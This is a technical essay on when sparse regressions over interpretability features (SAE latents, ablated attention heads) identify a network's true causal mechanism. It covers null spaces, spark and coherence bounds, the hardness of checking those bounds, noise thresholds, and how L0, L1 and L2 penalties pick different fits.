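# Identifying sparse causal mechanisms when candidate features outnumber samples

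## The problem: more candidate features than samples

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's outputs by the computations inside it. A researcher in this field might ask which parts of a language model do its arithmetic, or which internal signals lead it to refuse a request. The answer is often a short list, such as five components out of a thousand. The researcher picks that list from thousands or even millions of candidates, often with fewer measurements than candidates. Geneticists face a similar problem when they look for the few genes behind a disease and have more genes than patients. When candidates outnumber measurements, many different lists fit the measurements perfectly, so the researcher needs another rule to choose among them. The usual rule is to prefer the shortest list, or something close to it, but it is harder to determine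 whether the shortest list is the true one.

### The parts of a network

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. They form a vector, or list of numbers, and in some layers each entry belongs to a single neuron. Most current language models are transformers. Each transformer layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and a multi-layer perceptron, which transforms the information at each position separately. These components all add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that this lets researchers split a network's internal state into a sum of contributions from individual components.

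A feature is whatever in the activations corresponds to a concept, such as "French text" or "praise". Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so most work treats a feature as a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular pattern across many neurons. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, by giving the features directions that overlap a little. Barez and colleagues call this a hypothesis because neurons that respond to several concepts can also arise in other ways. If it is right, candidate features outnumber dimensions before anyone runs an experiment. The term "candidate feature" is broader than "feature" and covers any variable that an explanation may use, whether a neuron, a direction, an attention head or a connection between two components.

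Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the most common tool for finding such directions. An SAE is a small second network trained on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each entry in this list is called a latent and has its own direction, and together these directions form the dictionary. The decoder rebuilds the original vector by adding up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its latent's strength. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises using many latents at once.

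A circuit describes how some of a network's features and components work together. It is a subgraph of the network's components and connections that researchers claim produces a certain behaviour, and it is faithful to the extent that it reproduces what the full network does. Researchers test such claims by ablation, in which they replace a component's activation with zero, an average, or its value on another input, and see what changes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that, by default, an intervention on one prompt supports a conclusion about that component on that prompt only.

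### The linear model

A single equation covers most of the selection problems in this area:

y = Xβ

Here y is a column of n observed outputs. The design matrix X is a table with n rows, one for each sample, and p columns, one for each candidate feature. The unknown β holds p coefficients, which give the weight of each candidate. Written out for sample i, the equation is

y_i = X_i1 β_1 + X_i2 β_2 + … + X_ip β_p

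so every sample contributes one equation that the coefficients must satisfy. An exact fit is a set of coefficients that satisfies all n equations with no error. The support is the set of features whose coefficients are not zero, and s is its size. Real measurements contain noise, so in practice researchers often write y = Xβ + ε and accept a small error ε.

Suppose a researcher has two prompts and three latents, A, B and C. A and C are active at strength 1 on the first prompt, B and C are active at strength 1 on the second, and the behaviour scores 2 on both. An exact linear fit must satisfy β_A + β_C = 2 and β_B + β_C = 2. One solution gives A and B a weight of 2 each and C a weight of 0, another gives C a weight of 2 and the others 0, and a third gives all three a weight of 1. There are infinitely many more, as there always are when p exceeds n and an exact fit exists. A researcher who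 prefers sparse explanations would choose C alone, but the network may well compute its output from A and B, with C active for some unrelated reason. A third prompt on which A and B are active and C is not would distinguish the first two explanations, because the first predicts a score of 4 and the second a score of 0.

Researchers build this kind of preference into their methods through regularisation, which adds a penalty on the coefficients to select one fit from many. The L0 penalty counts the non-zero coefficients, the L1 penalty adds up their absolute values, and the L2 penalty adds up their squares.

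### Three places where candidates outnumber samples

The same equation appears in interpretability in at least three forms, which differ in what counts as a sample and therefore in how a researcher would get more samples.

The first case is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), where the researcher wants to write an activation vector h as a weighted sum of dictionary directions, h ≈ Dz. The columns of D are the directions and z holds their strengths, so h corresponds to y, D to X, and z to β. Each coordinate of h gives one equation, so it counts as one sample. The number of candidates is the size of the dictionary, which developers usually set to a multiple of the vector's length. Barez and colleagues give four to eight as the standard multiple for the middle layers of a network. With a multiple of eight, a vector of 4,096 coordinates gives 4,096 equations in 32,768 unknowns. One popular type of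 SAE allows only a fixed number of latents to be active at once, commonly between 32 and 150. With a limit of 32, only about one candidate in a thousand can have a non-zero coefficient.

More prompts do not help with this shortage as long as the dictionary stays fixed. A second prompt adds 4,096 equations, but its activation vector has its own 32,768 unknown strengths. Whoever built the dictionary chose the ratio of candidates to samples.

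In the second case, the researcher looks across many prompts and asks which latents are associated with a behaviour or a property of the text. Each sample is now one prompt. Each row of X lists how strongly every latent activates on that prompt, and y records the behaviour or a label. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) used 4,096 film-review sentences labelled as positive or negative, and a dictionary of 32,768 latents for the small language model Pythia-70M, which gives eight candidates per sample. The study's statistical method needed more samples than candidates, so Enkhbayar first cut the candidates to the 512 latents with the highest average activation. The labels record the sentiment of each sentence, not what the model did with it, so a regression on them concerns what information the latents carry.

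Other studies of this kind have even fewer samples per candidate. The classifiers in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) had between 2 and 1,024 labelled examples, and one of the dictionaries has about 16,000 latents. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) used a dictionary of about 512,000 latents. The researchers compared each latent's average activation in the two classes, kept the latents with the largest differences, and fitted a classifier with an L1 penalty to those; about 1,000 latents worked well. Filtering latents first makes the regression manageable, but it is itself a form of feature selection. The final classifier cannot use a latent that the filter removed, however small the penalty, and Enkhbayar concedes that filtering by average activation may drop rare but important features.

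In the third case, component ablation, a researcher switches off a random subset of a network's components, measures how well the network still performs, and repeats this with other subsets. Each run is one sample. A component's entry in X is 1 if the run switched it off and 0 if not, y is the performance, and each coefficient estimates how much performance changes when that component is switched off. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists such linear models as one of three families of component attribution methods. The other two are methods that perturb components and compare the results directly, and methods that use gradients.

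Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, applied compressed sensing to Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads (32 layers of 32). They used as few as 100 runs to find the heads behind the model's mathematical ability. In each run they set the outputs of chosen heads to zero and measured accuracy on 100 school mathematics problems. Each run yields a single accuracy figure, so the model's 10,000 answers gave them only 100 equations for 1,024 unknown coefficients. They solved for the coefficients with the Lasso, a regression with an L1 penalty.

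This is reasonable under two assumptions that Bair and colleagues state. The first is sparsity, which means that only a few heads matter much for a given task. The second is additivity, which means that the effect of removing several heads together is roughly the sum of their separate effects. A network is not a linear system, and the method treats any interaction between heads as noise.

Samples are scarce here because each one takes compute to produce. Switching off the 1,024 heads one at a time takes 1,024 runs, which gives one equation per unknown and lets the researcher read each coefficient directly. A more careful search, which removes the most important head and retests the others until it has found five, takes about 5,120 runs. With even more runs, researchers can drop the sparsity penalty. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language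 Models* (2025) uses 10,000 runs for each input, nearly ten times the number of heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Each run switches off 75% of the heads, and a linear regression is fitted to the results.

### Identifiability

In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely, given its assumptions. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, applied this idea to explanations of neural networks. They call an explanation identifiable when it is the only one that meets fixed standards of validity. In terms of evidence, this means that under stated assumptions, only one explanation is compatible with all the data anyone could collect.

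What data a researcher "could collect" depends on what they can do to the network. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causality in interpretability, illustrate this with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. A researcher can tell them apart with a magnet, but not by looking at them or weighing them. Similarly, two explanations may agree on every prompt and differ only under ablation. Joshi and colleagues use the term equivalence class for hypotheses that the available interactions cannot separate. Often, a researcher can identify only the class. For instance, a dictionary counts as identified even if the order and scale of its directions are undetermined, since neither affects the sums the dictionary can produce.

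Rival explanations can therefore survive for two reasons. The first is underdetermination, where the samples are too few or too alike to rule out the rivals, and more or better samples could help. In the toy case above, one more prompt would have removed the ambiguity. The second is causal redundancy, where the network contains several mechanisms that each suffice for the behaviour, so rivals remain even with unlimited data.

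### Four aims that are easy to confuse

With more candidate features than samples, fitting the observed outputs is easy. As long as no row of X is a linear combination of the other rows, some set of coefficients reproduces any outputs exactly, even randomly shuffled labels. In that case, a perfect fit to 4,096 sentences with 32,768 latents would not be evidence that the latents have to do with sentiment.

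Prediction is more demanding than fitting because the coefficients must also work on samples that weren't used to choose them. Coefficients fitted to shuffled labels fail this test. But if two latents rise and fall together in ordinary text, either one predicts as well as the other, so good predictions don't show which one belongs in the explanation.

Recovering the support means identifying exactly which features have non-zero coefficients in the true β. This assumes that a true β exists, meaning that the linear model is correct and its columns are the right ones. A method can predict well while selecting the wrong features, and it can select the right features but get their coefficients wrong.

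Recovering the causal mechanism means finding out how the network produces the behaviour. Joshi and colleagues give the example of refusal. Activations in some layer may predict very accurately whether a model will refuse a request but play no part in the refusal, because something in an earlier layer drives both. They also cite cases in which a classifier read a concept from the activations with high accuracy, but pushing the activations in the same direction did not reliably change the model's behaviour. Interventions do much to separate causes from mere predictors, but a list of important components can still not amount to a mechanism. Bair and colleagues' method found heads that were necessary for a task but not sufficient for it. When they kept those heads and switched off most of the others, the model did the task badly.

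### From a sparse fit to a mechanism

Researchers seldom write out the reasoning that takes them from a small set of selected features to a claim about how a network works. Méloux and colleagues state part of it. They name two key assumptions of the field: that an algorithm simpler than the full network can explain its behaviour, and that a sparse subset of the network carries out this algorithm. They think researchers also take for granted that the explanation is unique. The full argument has five premises.

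1. The candidates include the network's real variables. If the network computes with a quantity that has no column in X, no selection rule can return it.
2. The mechanism uses few of them. Only a small number of the p candidates take part in producing the behaviour.
3. The samples tell the candidates apart. The coordinates, prompts or ablation runs differ enough that any small set of wrong features fails to reproduce at least one observed output.
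4. The selection rule returns the smallest adequate set. Among all the sets that reproduce the outputs, the penalty or search that the researcher actually uses ends at the one with the fewest features.
5. Only one such set exists. No other set of the same size is adequate too, however much data the researcher collects.

Therefore the selected set is the mechanism.

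## How many exact fits there are, and when the sparsest is the only one

A sparse fit can identify a mechanism only if no other equally small set of features reproduces the data. When the data contain no noise, linear algebra gives a condition that guarantees this. This condition depends only on the columns of the design matrix X and the number of features in the fit, so it applies whether the samples are coordinates of an activation vector, prompts or ablation runs.

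### The null space

Suppose a researcher has found one exact fit β, so that Xβ = y. Let v be any list of p numbers for which Xv = 0. Then

X(β + v) = Xβ + Xv = y + 0 = y

so β + v is an exact fit as well. The reverse also holds. If β and β′ both fit exactly, then X(β′ − β) = y − y = 0, so the two fits differ by some v of this kind. The vectors v with Xv = 0 form the null space of X. The full set of exact fits is therefore any one fit plus everything in the null space.

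The dimension of the null space is the number of independent directions in which the coefficients can move without changing any predicted output. It equals p minus the number of linearly independent rows of X, so it is at least p − n, because X has only n rows. The experiment by Bair and colleagues had 1,024 attention heads and 100 ablation runs, so the coefficients can move in at least 924 independent directions while the fit stays exact.

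The earlier toy case with two prompts and the latents A, B and C makes this concrete. With C rescaled so that every column has length 1, the columns of X are

A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (0.707, 0.707)

where 0.707 is 1/√2, rounded. The outputs are now y = (1, 1) and the true coefficients are (1, 1, 0), so the network uses A and B but not C. Here p − n = 1, and the null space consists of all multiples of (1, 1, −1.414), because 1 − 1.414 × 0.707 = 0 in both samples. Every exact fit therefore has the form

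(1 − a, 1 − a, 1.414a)

for some number a. Setting a = 0 gives the true coefficients. Setting a = 1 gives (0, 0, 1.414), which explains everything by C alone. Setting a = −1 gives (2, 2, −1.414), in which C appears to suppress the behaviour. A researcher who read these coefficients as a mechanism could conclude that C does nothing, does everything or works against the behaviour, and all three conclusions would match the data perfectly.

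More samples help only if at least one adds a row to X that is not a weighted sum of the existing rows. Lu (2026), in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization*, points out that adding rows can shrink the null space but never enlarge it, and that rescaling or reordering rows leaves it unchanged. If a hundred paraphrases of a prompt produce the same activations, they count as one sample. The extra prompt proposed earlier, with A and B active and C inactive, removes the ambiguity because the vector (1, 1, −1.414) gives 2 on it rather than 0, and so is no longer in the null space.

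### Counting the sparse fits

Most of these infinitely many exact fits use every available feature, and nobody would propose them as explanations. There are fewer sparse fits, but still a great many.

Suppose the columns of X are in general position, meaning that any n of them are linearly independent. If a researcher picks n columns and ignores the rest, the n samples become n equations in n unknowns, which have exactly one solution. Every choice of n columns thus yields an exact fit with at most n features. The number of such choices is

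p! / (n! (p − n)!)

For n = 50 samples and p = 1,000 candidates, this is about 10^85.

The number of different fits can be smaller, because different choices of columns may give the same fit. In the three-feature example, there are three ways to pick two columns. Picking A and B gives the true fit, while picking C with either A or B gives a fit that uses C alone. If the true fit uses five features out of 1,000, any choice of 50 columns that contains all five gives the true coefficients and sets the other 45 to zero. But only about one choice in four million contains all five, and all the others give a false fit.

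Exact fits with fewer than n features are much rarer. The weighted sums of 49 columns fill only a 49-dimensional slice of the 50-dimensional space that contains y. There are finitely many such slices, and outputs drawn at random from a continuous range have zero probability of landing on any of them. Random outputs therefore always have exact fits with 50 features and almost never have one with 49. So an exact fit that uses 10 features for 50 samples is evidence that the outputs have some simple relation to the candidates, which is the reason to prefer sparse fits. It does not settle whether two different sets of 10 could both fit exactly.

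### The spark and the uniqueness theorem

*Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization* (Donoho and Elad, 2003) studies when the sparsest way to write a signal as a sum of dictionary elements is unique. The answer depends on the spark. The spark of X is the smallest number of linearly dependent columns, or equivalently the smallest number of non-zero entries in any non-zero vector of the null space. Rank, by contrast, is the largest number of linearly independent columns, so a matrix can have the highest possible rank and still contain a small group of dependent columns.

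A short proof shows that if an exact fit uses fewer than spark/2 features, every other exact fit uses more features than that one.

1. Suppose β fits exactly with s features, and a different β′ fits exactly with s features or fewer.
2. Their difference β − β′ lies in the null space, since both produce the same y.
3. The difference has at most 2s non-zero entries, because an entry can be non-zero only where β or β′ is.
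4. So X has a group of at most 2s dependent columns, and its spark is at most 2s.
5. If s is less than spark/2, this is impossible, so no such β′ exists.

The limit of spark/2 cannot be raised for all coefficient vectors at once. Alexeev, Cahill and Mixon (2011), in *Full Spark Frames*, note that there are always coefficient vectors with spark/2 or more non-zero entries that are not the unique sparsest fit. One can build such a case from a non-zero vector v that satisfies Xv = 0 with as few non-zero entries as possible. Splitting those entries into two halves and moving one half to the other side of the equation gives two sets of features, of equal or nearly equal size, that produce exactly the same outputs.

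With n samples, the spark is at most n + 1, because any n + 1 columns of length n are dependent. A matrix in general position reaches this maximum. *On the error of estimating the sparsest solution of underdetermined linear systems* (2011) notes that under this condition, a fit with at most n/2 features is the unique sparsest one. For 50 samples and 1,000 candidates in general position, the spark is 51, so at most one of the roughly 10^85 exact fits uses 25 features or fewer, and if one does, it is the sparsest.

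Random data is also normally in general position. Alexeev and colleagues cite a proof that a matrix whose entries are independent continuous random variables has the maximum spark with probability one. Activations from a trained network are not independent random numbers, though, so a researcher cannot assume they are in general position.

### Coherence and duplicate columns

The spark is hard to compute, but a much simpler quantity provides a lower limit for it. First rescale every column of X to length 1. The mutual coherence μ is then the largest inner product, ignoring sign, between any two different columns. It is 0 if all columns are at right angles and 1 if two columns point in the same or opposite directions. The limit is

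spark ≥ 1 + 1/μ

To see why, suppose k columns x_1, …, x_k are dependent, so that their weighted sum is zero for some weights c_1, …, c_k that are not all zero. Let c_1 be the largest weight in absolute value. The inner product of the weighted sum with x_1 is also zero, so the other k − 1 terms must cancel c_1. Each of those terms is at most μ|c_1| in absolute value, so (k − 1)μ must be at least 1, which gives k ≥ 1 + 1/μ. By the uniqueness theorem, an exact fit that uses fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 features is therefore the unique sparsest one.

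In the three-feature example, μ is 0.707, the inner product of A and C. The limit gives a spark of at least 2.41, and since the spark is a whole number it must be at least 3, which is its actual value.

In larger problems the coherence guarantee is much weaker than the spark guarantee. When there are more columns than dimensions, some columns must overlap, and Alexeev and colleagues give the minimum overlap as μ² ≥ (p − n)/(n(p − 1)). The table applies this bound to the cases so far. Its last two columns give the largest fit each guarantee covers under ideal conditions, which are general position for the spark and the lowest possible μ for coherence.

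| Case | Samples n | Candidates p | Null space dimension, at least | Largest fit guaranteed by spark | Largest fit guaranteed by coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 50 | 1,000 | 950 | 25 | 4 |
| Ablation runs on the heads of Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 1,024 | 924 | 50 | 5 |
| One activation vector and an SAE dictionary | 4,096 | 32,768 | 28,672 | 2,048 | 34 |

The last row is relevant to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which usually have 32 to 150 active latents. Even for a dictionary with the lowest possible coherence, the coherence guarantee would hold only near the bottom of that range. The spark guarantee covers many more active latents, but using it requires knowing the spark of a trained dictionary. The theorem is also about exact fits, whereas SAEs reconstruct activations only approximately.

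Duplicate columns are the extreme case. Tillmann and Pfetsch (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property*, give a matrix with three rows and four columns whose first two columns are both (1, 1, 0). Its rank is 3, the highest possible, but its spark is only 2. The uniqueness theorem then covers only fits with fewer than one feature, so it doesn't apply to any fit that uses a feature. If the true mechanism uses the first column, a fit that uses the second column instead is just as accurate and just as sparse. Near-duplicate latents in a learned dictionary cause a milder version of the same problem.

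A column of zeros is worse still, because it is linearly dependent by itself and reduces the spark to 1. Tables of latent activations can easily contain such columns, since most latents are inactive on most text. A latent that never activates on the chosen prompts can have any coefficient without changing the fit. Two latents that activate only on the same single prompt have proportional columns, so they count as duplicates even if they respond to different things in other text. The researcher can safely drop an all-zero column, since the samples contain no information about it. But the samples don't justify dropping one of two duplicates, which would require a prompt on which the two latents differ.

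A sparse fit can be unique even when the spark is low. In Tillmann and Pfetsch's matrix, the third column is (0, 0, 1), and outputs proportional to it have only one fit with a single feature. The spark is the size of the smallest linearly dependent group of columns in the table, and the features in a particular mechanism may all lie outside that group.

### When the truth is not the sparsest fit

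In the three-feature example the spark is 3, so an exact fit with fewer than 1.5 features is guaranteed to be the unique sparsest fit. The fit that uses C alone meets this condition, even though it is not the true mechanism.

This does not contradict the theorem, which is about exact fits, not how the data arose. To conclude that the sparsest fit is the true one, a researcher must also assume that the true mechanism uses fewer than spark/2 features. Here it uses two, so the assumption fails. A researcher can't detect this from the data, because a network that used C with a weight of 1.414 would have produced the same outputs. The assumption that the mechanism is sparse enough therefore needs support from something other than the fit.

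For other outputs, several fits can tie for sparsest. Suppose the true coefficients are (1, 2, 0), so that y = (1, 2). A and B fit exactly with weights 1 and 2, A and C with weights −1 and 2.83, and B and C with weights 1 and 1.41. No single feature fits, so all three pairs are equally sparse and we cannot choose among them by sparsity. *Nonuniqueness of Solutions of a Class of ℓ0-minimization Problems* (Xu, 2020) characterises when ties like this arise in a broader class of problems.

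The spark/2 limit is a worst case, and the sparsest fit is usually unique well beyond it. Suppose the columns are in general position and the truth uses s features, with s less than n. A different set of s or fewer columns can reproduce y only if y also lies in the space those columns span. That space overlaps the span of the true columns only in a subspace of lower dimension. If the true coefficients are drawn at random from a continuous range, y has zero probability of falling in that subspace. With 50 samples, a true mechanism of 30 features would almost always be the unique sparsest fit, even though uniqueness is guaranteed only up to 25. The exceptions are special combinations of coefficients that happen to cancel. Training may well make some of these combinations more likely, so the argument is less certain for a trained network than for random coefficients. It also doesn't apply to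 the three-feature example, where s equals n.

### Why researchers can't simply check the condition

Computing the spark of a given X would show whether it is large enough, but Tillmann and Pfetsch proved that this computation is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the matrix, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Their proof uses the clique problem, which asks whether a graph contains k points that are all directly connected to each other. They turn the graph into a matrix with one column for each connection, which has a minimal dependent group of k(k − 1)/2 columns exactly when the graph contains k such points. A fast method for finding the smallest dependent group would therefore also give a fast solution to the clique problem, which is known to be NP-hard.

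Finding the sparsest fit is also NP-hard. In practice, researchers use faster substitutes such as the L1 penalty, which comes with conditions of its own. One is the restricted isometry property. A matrix has this property at sparsity k, with a constant δ between 0 and 1, if

(1 − δ)‖β‖² ≤ ‖Xβ‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖β‖²

for every β with at most k non-zero entries, where ‖β‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Roughly speaking, X must not stretch or shrink sparse vectors very much. Another is the nullspace property, which requires that no vector in the null space has most of its weight on a few entries. Tillmann and Pfetsch showed that computing the best constant for either of them is NP-hard as well.

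A separate proof in *Certifying the restricted isometry property is hard* (2012) shows that a fast test for the restricted isometry property could also determine whether a matrix's spark is greater than k. The proof scales the matrix down until the upper inequality always holds. For a δ extremely close to 1, the lower inequality then holds exactly when the spark is greater than k.

Even confirming that a matrix is in general position is computationally hard, as Alexeev and colleagues proved under a slightly stronger assumption than the usual one in complexity theory. With 50 samples and 1,000 candidates, the direct method would test all 10^85 choices of 50 columns. Coherence is easy to compute because it takes only one inner product for each pair of columns, which is about 500,000 for 1,000 candidates and 537 million for a dictionary of 32,768 latents. But as the table shows, the resulting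 guarantee covers only fits that use very few candidates.

These results concern the hardest cases, and a particular matrix may be easy to analyse. For example, if two columns are identical, a search over pairs will find them quickly. Researchers who design their own samples can also choose a type of random matrix that has good properties with high probability. Ablation experiments allow this to some extent, since the researcher decides which components to switch off in each run, but a trained SAE dictionary is already fixed.

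### Noise and the all-or-nothing threshold

So far we have assumed exact measurements, which let us distinguish two sparse explanations whenever they predict different outputs. With noise, the predicted outputs have to differ by more than the noise.

The columns (1, 0) and (0.999, 0.045) are linearly independent, so with exact data one could always tell which of them produced y. But replacing the first with the second, at the same weight of 1, changes the outputs by only about 0.045 in total, and measurement error of that size would hide the difference. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov write in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise* (2006) that finding sparse representations must in general be unstable when there is noise, but they show that stable recovery is possible if the true representation is sparse enough and the dictionary of columns has a favourable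 structure.

Lu describes a condition of this kind, the restricted eigenvalue property. It requires a constant κ > 0 such that

‖Xβ‖² ≥ κ‖β‖²

for every β with at most 2s non-zero entries. Since the difference between two s-sparse coefficient vectors has at most 2s non-zero entries, two explanations that are far apart must then also predict outputs that are far apart. A spark greater than 2s ensures only that the predicted outputs are not identical.

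How many samples does noise require? Reeves, Xu and Zadik (2019), in *The All-or-Nothing Phenomenon in Sparse Linear Regression*, found a sharp answer for one idealised model. In it, y = Xβ + ε, where every entry of X is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution and every entry of the noise ε is an independent normal draw with variance σ². The true β has exactly s entries equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, and every set of s features is equally likely. The critical number of samples is

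n* = 2s log(p/s) / log(1 + s/σ²)

Here s/σ² is the signal-to-noise ratio. The result holds in the limit as p grows, with s a vanishing fraction of p and s/σ² above some constant. With slightly more than n* samples, a search over all sets of s features recovers almost the entire true set. With slightly fewer, no method can recover even a small fixed fraction of the true features or tell the data apart from pure noise. The impossibility part also requires s to be somewhat smaller than the square root of p.

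Identifying one set of s features among p takes about s log(p/s) units of information, and one noisy sample can supply at most ½ log(1 + s/σ²) units. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives n*. The limit on each sample also explains why the transition is so abrupt. A sample supplies the maximum only while the researcher knows essentially nothing about β. If n* samples are just enough to identify the set, each must have supplied the maximum, so the researcher knew almost nothing about β until the end.

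For p = 1,000 and s = 5, the formula gives about 22 samples at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 and about 11 at a ratio of 100. These numbers are only rough guides, because the theorem holds in the limit of large p. They also apply to an exhaustive search, which quickly becomes infeasible. When the paper appeared, it was largely unknown whether a fast algorithm could succeed with only slightly more than n* samples. Reeves and colleagues cite an earlier result that the Lasso recovers the exact set from about 2s ln(p − s) samples, which is 69 in this example.

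Bair and colleagues' 100 runs on 1,024 heads would be enough by both standards if five heads mattered. But the theorem assumes that the true features have equal, additive effects. It also assumes normally distributed entries in X, while each head in an ablation run is either on or off. That assumption fits prompt data even less well, because latents that respond to related concepts are active on the same text. A researcher can learn from the theorem that a small shortfall in samples may make the whole answer unrecoverable, but should not use n* to plan an experiment on a network.

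Later work found the same abrupt change in other models. *It was "all" for "nothing"* (2021) lists group testing, in which one looks for a few positive items by testing pools of them, and sparse forms of principal component analysis. The paper also proves that the change occurs in a class of noiseless problems where the number of true features, s, is any vanishing fraction of the number of candidates, p. Reeves and colleagues explain that if s instead grows in proportion to p, the error can still drop suddenly, but from one intermediate value to another.

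Unlike in the general problem, a single sample is enough to identify β in the idealised model without noise. The coefficients are all 0 or 1, so the output is the sum of some of the entries in the row, and when the entries are random real numbers, no two subsets have the same sum. The same assumption would resolve the three-feature example. Of all the exact fits (1 − a, 1 − a, 1.414a), only the true one, (1, 1, 0), consists entirely of zeros and ones, whereas a preference for fewer features would select (0, 0, 1.414). For network components, researchers rarely know what values the coefficients can take.

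### Sparse systems that perfect data do not identify

*Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations* (Casolo, Becker and Kilbertus, 2025) shows that a sparse system can remain unidentified even when a researcher observes its behaviour continuously and without noise.

They study systems of m variables that change over time according to

dx/dt = Ax

where x lists the current values of the variables and A is an m × m matrix. Each entry of A gives the influence of one variable on the rate of change of another. For each variable, this is a regression like the ones above. Every moment in time is a sample, the m variables are the candidate features, and the corresponding row of A holds the coefficients. One trajectory, meaning the course of the system from one starting point, contains infinitely many samples.

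Earlier work had established that almost all such systems are identifiable from a single trajectory. Casolo and colleagues point out that this holds for dense matrices, in which every variable may influence every other. They considered random matrices in which each entry is zero with probability q and otherwise takes a value from a continuous distribution. As m grows, there is a sharp threshold at

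q = 1 − ln(m)/m

The probability that the system is globally unidentifiable approaches 1 if the share of zeros is clearly above this threshold, and 0 if it is clearly below. In a globally unidentifiable system, for every possible starting point, some other matrix produces exactly the same trajectory. The threshold is about 0.77 for 10 variables and 0.92 for 50.

Sparsity makes A harder to identify here largely by producing rows of zeros. A variable whose row in A is all zeros never changes. If two variables never change, their values stay in a fixed proportion, so their data columns are duplicates up to scale. When one of them influences a third variable, attributing that influence to the other fits the data equally well. Casolo and colleagues' lower bound on the probability of unidentifiability is the chance that at least two rows are entirely zero. For 10 variables, it is about 3% when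 70% of the entries are zero and about 91% when 90% are. They also found similar problems in sparse matrices without rows of zeros.

Real systems can be this sparse. Casolo and colleagues cite a network of 1,690 genes in the poplar *Populus trichocarpa*, in which about 99.7% of the possible connections are absent, slightly above the threshold of 99.6%. A network of 1,222 genes in *E. coli* lacks about 99.9% of the possible connections, also above its threshold.

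Their definition allows rival matrices that aren't sparse, but a preference for sparse matrices wouldn't remove all the rivals. When two variables are constant, moving an influence from one to the other leaves the number of non-zero entries the same. The authors also tested whether practical methods avoid this problem. They generated systems with 3 to 50 variables and fitted them with two methods that favour sparse solutions, SINDy (a regression that sets small coefficients to zero) and a neural network trained with an L1 penalty. They kept only the estimates that reproduced the observed trajectory well and compared the pattern of zeros in each with the true pattern. For both methods, the patterns generally matched less well as the true systems became sparser. SINDy's results improved again on very sparse systems with few variables, but the authors attribute this to the method's setting coefficients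 to zero, which is usually right when nearly all of them are zero.

The theory covers linear systems with no outside influences, in which the researcher can observe every variable. A transformer's computation is not linear, so the threshold does not carry over to it. More generally, even infinitely many samples from one run of a system can be too alike to identify it. The matrices that fit that run exactly make different predictions for other starting points, so the problem is underdetermination rather than causal redundancy. Casolo and colleagues note that a researcher who can choose the starting points can always identify the system fully.

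## What each penalty selects

A penalty selects, from all the exact fits, the one whose coefficients are smallest by a particular measure. The minimum-L2 fit has the smallest sum of squared coefficients, the minimum-L1 fit (called basis pursuit in signal processing) has the smallest sum of absolute values, and the minimum-L0 fit has the fewest non-zero coefficients.

### Three choices from the same data

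In the three-feature example, the true coefficients are (1, 1, 0), and every exact fit has the form (1 − a, 1 − a, 1.414a). The sum of squares is

2(1 − a)² + 2a²

which is smallest at a = 0.5. The minimum-L2 fit is therefore (0.5, 0.5, 0.707), and it gives some of the credit to all three features. Squaring makes one large coefficient more expensive than several small ones, so the L2 penalty tends to spread weight over features that overlap. As Fan and Lv (2009), in *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space*, point out, it does not select variables at all.

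For values of a between 0 and 1, the sum of absolute values is

2(1 − a) + 1.414a = 2 − 0.586a

which falls until a reaches 1 and rises after that. The minimum-L1 fit is (0, 0, 1.414), or C alone. The L0 fit is the same, since no other exact fit uses a single feature. None of the three penalties returns the true coefficients.

A researcher can end up with the L2 fit without choosing it. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a model, reduces the squared error in small steps, and in linear regression each step adds a weighted sum of the rows of X to β. If β starts at zero, it remains a weighted sum of the rows. Such a vector is at right angles to the null space, so adding any nonzero vector from the null space makes it longer. The exact fit that gradient descent approaches from zero is therefore the one with the smallest L2 penalty. This argument does not carry over directly to deep networks.

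The L1 fit contains zeros for a different reason. As we move in a straight line from one exact fit to another, the sum of absolute values changes at a constant rate until some coefficient crosses zero. We can therefore always find a minimum where coefficients are zero, and at least one minimum-L1 fit has no more than n non-zero coefficients, where n is the number of samples. With 100 ablation runs on 1,024 attention heads, an exact L1 fit never needs more than 100 heads, so a fit that uses nearly 100 is not evidence of a sparse mechanism.

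Duplicate columns show the difference between the penalties most clearly. If two features have the same column and their true coefficients are 1 and 0, the L2 fit is 0.5 for each. The L1 penalty does not distinguish (1, 0) from (0.5, 0.5) or (0.3, 0.7), since each pair sums to 1. The L0 penalty leaves a tie between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the software will return one of them based on something irrelevant, such as column order.

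Most researchers who want a sparse answer use L1 instead of L0 because linear programming can find the L1 fit quickly. They then need to know when the L1 and L0 fits match each other and the true mechanism.

### Why the units matter

Suppose the researcher records C in a unit twice as large, so that its column becomes (0.354, 0.354). The coefficient of C must double to give the same outputs, and the exact fits are now (1 − a, 1 − a, 2.828a). For a between 0 and 1, the sum of absolute values is 2 + 0.828a, which is smallest at a = 0, so the L1 fit is now the true one, (1, 1, 0).

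| Length of column C | L2 fit | L1 fit | L0 fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.707) | (0, 0, 1.414) | (0, 0, 1.414) |
| 0.5 | (0.8, 0.8, 0.566) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 2.828) |
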